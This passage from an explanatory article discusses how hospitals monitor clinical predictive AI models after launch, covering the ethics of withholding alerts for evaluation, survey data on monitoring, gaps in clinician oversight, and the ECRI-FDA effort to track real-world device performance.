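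One objection is that hiding alerts to get this information harms some patients. If alerts prevent a third of the deteriorations among correctly flagged patients, ten of those 30 patients would not have deteriorated if staff had seen the alert. The patients did not choose to take that risk, and a hospital that bought the model because it believed the alerts would help patients can't easily justify hiding them.

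The usual defense of withholding alerts is that nobody knows yet whether they help, and that needless treatment also does harm. This argument is fair early on but weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates. The hospital could reduce the harm from withholding alerts by doing so only for patients just above the threshold, where the expected benefit is smallest, and by leaving staff free to call for help as usual. The results would then apply only to patients near the threshold, and the hospital would need more patients to detect what is likely a smaller effect. An ethics committee should review the plan and decide whether patients must give consent.

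The staged launch gives the invented hospital a better opportunity for comparison. Wards still waiting for the alerts can run the model silently, so no one has to switch off an alert that staff already rely on. Once every ward has the alerts, withholding them permanently would be hard to defend unless their benefit was in serious doubt.

### How far hospitals do this

In the federal survey, 58% of American hospitals with predictive models said they evaluated or monitored all or most of them after launch. Published accounts are much harder to find. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 articles, and only a few of the 18 they included described monitoring of a live or nearly live system. Most of that evidence came from rich countries, and much of it from radiology. The review excluded hospitals' internal reports, so it may have missed much routine monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance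 of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) also calls real examples rare.

Clinician oversight seems to be especially neglected. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. That goes too far, because a study may not mention oversight that exists, or may have been written soon after launch. Still, the lack of any reported plan in all 12 studies suggests that few teams consider oversight an important part of a deployment.

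Asking clinicians to check each output is not an adequate substitute for monitoring the model. Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment* describes a paper that lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. BMJ Future Health (2026) questions whether clinicians who are already short of time can supervise an algorithm while caring for patients. A ward nurse can judge one alert but can't see that the model has started missing more patients, so someone needs paid time to look for such changes.

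Reports of individual errors are another source of evidence. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes an ECRI survey of 124 leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had met an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These figures cover many kinds of AI, including software that writes notes, and leave out errors nobody noticed. ECRI has extended its confidential reporting network to cover AI. The FDA's reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but the American Hospital Association points out that it has none for AI-specific problems such as a shift in the patient population.

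In November 2026 Schabacker announced that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. 康 (2026) reports in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data and that ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory. The results will appear on a public website with performance dashboards. A small hospital could use these to check whether a device that performs badly on its wards also performs badly elsewhere.

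ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable. More than 1,600 AI devices are authorized, so the project will probably have to start with a small selection. Because it concerns medical devices, it may also not cover the many risk scores that come with hospitals' record systems and have not had FDA review.
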